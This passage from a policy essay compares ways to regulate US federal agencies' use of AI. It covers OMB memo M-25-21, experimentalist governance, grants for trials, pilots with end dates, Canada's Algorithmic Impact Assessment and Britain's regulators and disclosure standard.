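No agency is known to have publicly committed to keeping its safeguards after the duty ended. Langevin's review of four agencies' compliance plans mentions no such commitment. She reports that the Labor Department's guidance on avoiding discrimination when using AI in hiring, published under Biden, has disappeared from government websites. If Illinois is right about the face recognition directive, Homeland Security also dropped a protection of its own.

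However, if an agency had quietly kept its notices, the public record probably wouldn't show it. None of the nine safeguard questions in OMB's 2025 inventory covers whether an agency tells people about AI or lets them opt out. A survey of the letters and web pages that agencies use would be better evidence. CBP still lets citizens decline face matching at the border, but that option belongs to a travel program older than M-24-10.

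Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that M-25-21 kept many of the earlier practices, which he took as a sign of wide support for guardrails. Minimum protections fell mainly where the two administrations disagreed.

Decentralization would offer some protection against weaker national requirements if agencies were as independent as states. California can keep a rule after the federal government drops it. But agencies answer to the same president, so a change that lowers the national minimum can also discourage them from keeping their own protections. A law passed by Congress would be harder to reverse, but also harder to correct if it required the wrong thing, as the history of the rules for research on people suggests.

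### Freedom in return for reporting

Several designs try to combine a minimum standard with local trials. In 1998 the legal scholars Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel proposed one called democratic experimentalism. A central body sets broad goals, and local units choose how to reach them. In return, the local units must report their results in a comparable form and explain their choices to their peers. The central body then uses the best results to raise the minimum standard, and the process repeats.

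Dorf and Sabel saw early versions of this in community policing, child protection and the regulation of nuclear power plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute that sends experts, many of them from other plants, to inspect each plant. The companies had a strong motive, because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. Agencies have a weaker motive, because a scandal over an AI tool at ICE does not threaten the housing department's budget.

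OMB would therefore have to give agencies a reason to report their error rates and accept reviews. It could publish a detailed default rule and let an agency depart from it only while the agency does both.

The reviews need not take much staff time. If each of the 24 largest agencies lent two people for two weeks a year, that would provide 96 weeks of work, enough for a team of four to spend a week at each agency. VA has 215 high-impact uses, so the team could check only a sample there. Measuring the error rates would take much longer, because staff would have to recheck decisions.

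M-25-21 requires Chief AI Officers to set up ways to measure how well high-impact AI performs, and it requires the impact assessment to compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process. But agencies don't have to publish these measurements. The independent reviewer must also work inside the agency, so an expert from another department cannot fill that role.

This design would help most with the second and fourth premises, that differences between agencies show what works and that other agencies adopt it. It would protect people while agencies learn only if the default were strong from the start.

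### Paying agencies to run trials

The political scientist Jenna Bednar distinguishes costly experiments, which governments are unlikely to try, from selfish ones, which other governments are unlikely to accept. To encourage the costly kind, she suggests four federal incentives: money, public attention, a national minimum standard that states may exceed, and rewards that a party can offer its politicians.

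Money and attention would be the best rewards for agencies, since party rewards make less sense for civil servants. Rechecking the 4,600 files in the housing agency's trial would take about 2,300 hours, so a grant covering little more than one employee for a year would pay for it. OMB could also publicize agencies that report useful failures, which might ease officials' fear of blame.

The government risks paying for the wrong result. Bednar points to the welfare reforms of the 1990s, after which the number of people receiving welfare fell by about 75 percent in ten years while the poverty rate hardly changed. She thinks the federal government had rewarded states for shrinking their welfare rolls, which they could do by restricting eligibility. Likewise, if OMB rewarded agencies for fewer successful appeals, they might make it harder to appeal. Paying for the rechecking itself, regardless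 of the result, would be safer.

A weak safeguard resembles Bednar's selfish kind of experiment, because the agency saves staff time while applicants suffer from the mistakes. Agencies don't need funding to try weak safeguards, and only a minimum standard or an outside check will stop them. M-25-21 sets a minimum standard but provides no money for trials.

### Trials with an end date

OMB could also let agencies try different safeguards for a fixed period and then apply the best version to all agencies. This resembles the policy tournament in the economic models, except that the winner need not be one agency's complete design.

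Eighteen months might be a reasonable length for the trial. The housing agency would need almost a year to collect its cases, and auditors and OMB would need time to examine them. M-24-10 lasted about a year before OMB replaced it, so even an agency that had started a trial on the first day would barely have finished collecting its data.

M-25-21's exemption for pilots could be a starting point, but it does not limit how long a pilot can last or require agencies to publish what they learned. A tool can also go back to being a pilot after deployment, as ICE's license plate reader did. OMB could close these gaps by requiring an end date, a measured outcome and a published result for every pilot of high-impact AI.

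An end date limits how long people bear the risk of a weak safeguard, which partly repairs the fifth premise. It also makes agencies more likely to adopt the best version, since OMB would require it. But OMB would need staff who can tell a good result from a lucky one, and it would have to review its choice when vendors replace their models. It should also not choose a version if no trial produced good evidence.

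### Canada's single assessment

Since April 2020, Canada's directive on automated decisions has required all federal departments to complete the same Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a new system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. Like M-25-21, the directive excludes national security systems.

The assessment is a questionnaire of roughly 100 questions. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels. These depend largely on whether the effects are easy to reverse and how long they last:

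- Level I: little or no effect, usually reversible and brief
- Level II: moderate effects, probably reversible and short-term
- Level III: high impact, with effects that are hard to reverse
- Level IV: very high impact, with irreversible effects

The duties grow with the level. A system may make a decision without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Systems at Level II and above also need review by an outside expert, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government management. Departments must publish the completed assessment.

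This would separate Mobile Fortify from an office assistant much better than arguments over "principal basis" do. But the department still answers the questions itself, and a lower score means less work for it. It can also reduce its score by reporting enough measures to limit the risk. Outsiders can challenge the answers only if the department publishes them.

Compliance seems to be incomplete. By April 2024 the researcher Joanna Redden had found 303 automated tools, most of them in federal departments, but the government had published only about 20 assessments. In November 2025 the government released its own register, which listed more than 400 AI systems at 42 institutions. Many of these tools do not make decisions about individuals, and the directive did not at first cover systems already in use. The gap between the number of tools and the number of assessments therefore overstates noncompliance,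 but it is large enough to suggest that some required assessments are missing.

### Britain's separate regulators

The United Kingdom has no single assessment. In 2023 its government set out five principles for AI, including fairness and a way to contest decisions, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. For example, the data protection regulator handles personal information, and the equality regulator handles discrimination. These regulators also oversee government departments.

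Such a regulator is independent of the department it checks, unlike any reviewer under M-25-21. In 2024 the data protection regulator found that the Home Office had not properly assessed the privacy risks of a pilot that tracked up to 600 migrants with GPS tags, and ordered it to improve its rules on the data. The tags did not use AI, but the case is otherwise similar to Mobile Fortify. But the regulator acted only after the pilot had ended, so the migrants had already worn the tags.

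Britain also has an algorithm disclosure standard, which has been compulsory for central departments since February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, which is broader than the American test. Each record explains how the tool works, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what risks it poses. The standard does not require departments to report a comparable error rate.

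Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025. A 2023 survey by the National Audit Office found that more than a third of 87 government bodies already used AI. As in Canada, these figures don't give a compliance rate, because the survey also counted tools that the standard doesn't cover.

The table compares the designs.

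| Design | Premises it mainly helps | Staff and data it needs | What M-25-21 has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor alone | Protection in the meantime | Someone to check compliance | Seven minimum practices, but agencies judge themselves |
| Freedom in return for reporting | Showing what works; adoption | Reviewers from other agencies and comparable error rates | Internal measurements and a Chief AI Officer Council |
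| Federal inducements | Willingness to run trials | Grants and auditors | No payments |
| Fixed trial period | Adoption; partly protection | Trial data and skilled evaluators at OMB | A pilot exemption with no maximum length |
| Canada's common assessment | Protection; partly fit to risk | Staff to complete and review each questionnaire | An assessment with seven topics, but no common score or duty to publish |
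| Britain's regulators and disclosure | Fit to risk; partly showing what works | Expert regulators and detailed public records | An inventory with less detail, and no outside regulator |

OMB already has the power to begin closing some of these gaps. M-25-21 requires agencies to be ready to show their compliance in "periodic accountability reviews". OMB could use those reviews to ask for error rates and invite experts from other agencies to examine them, starting with tools that can get someone detained.
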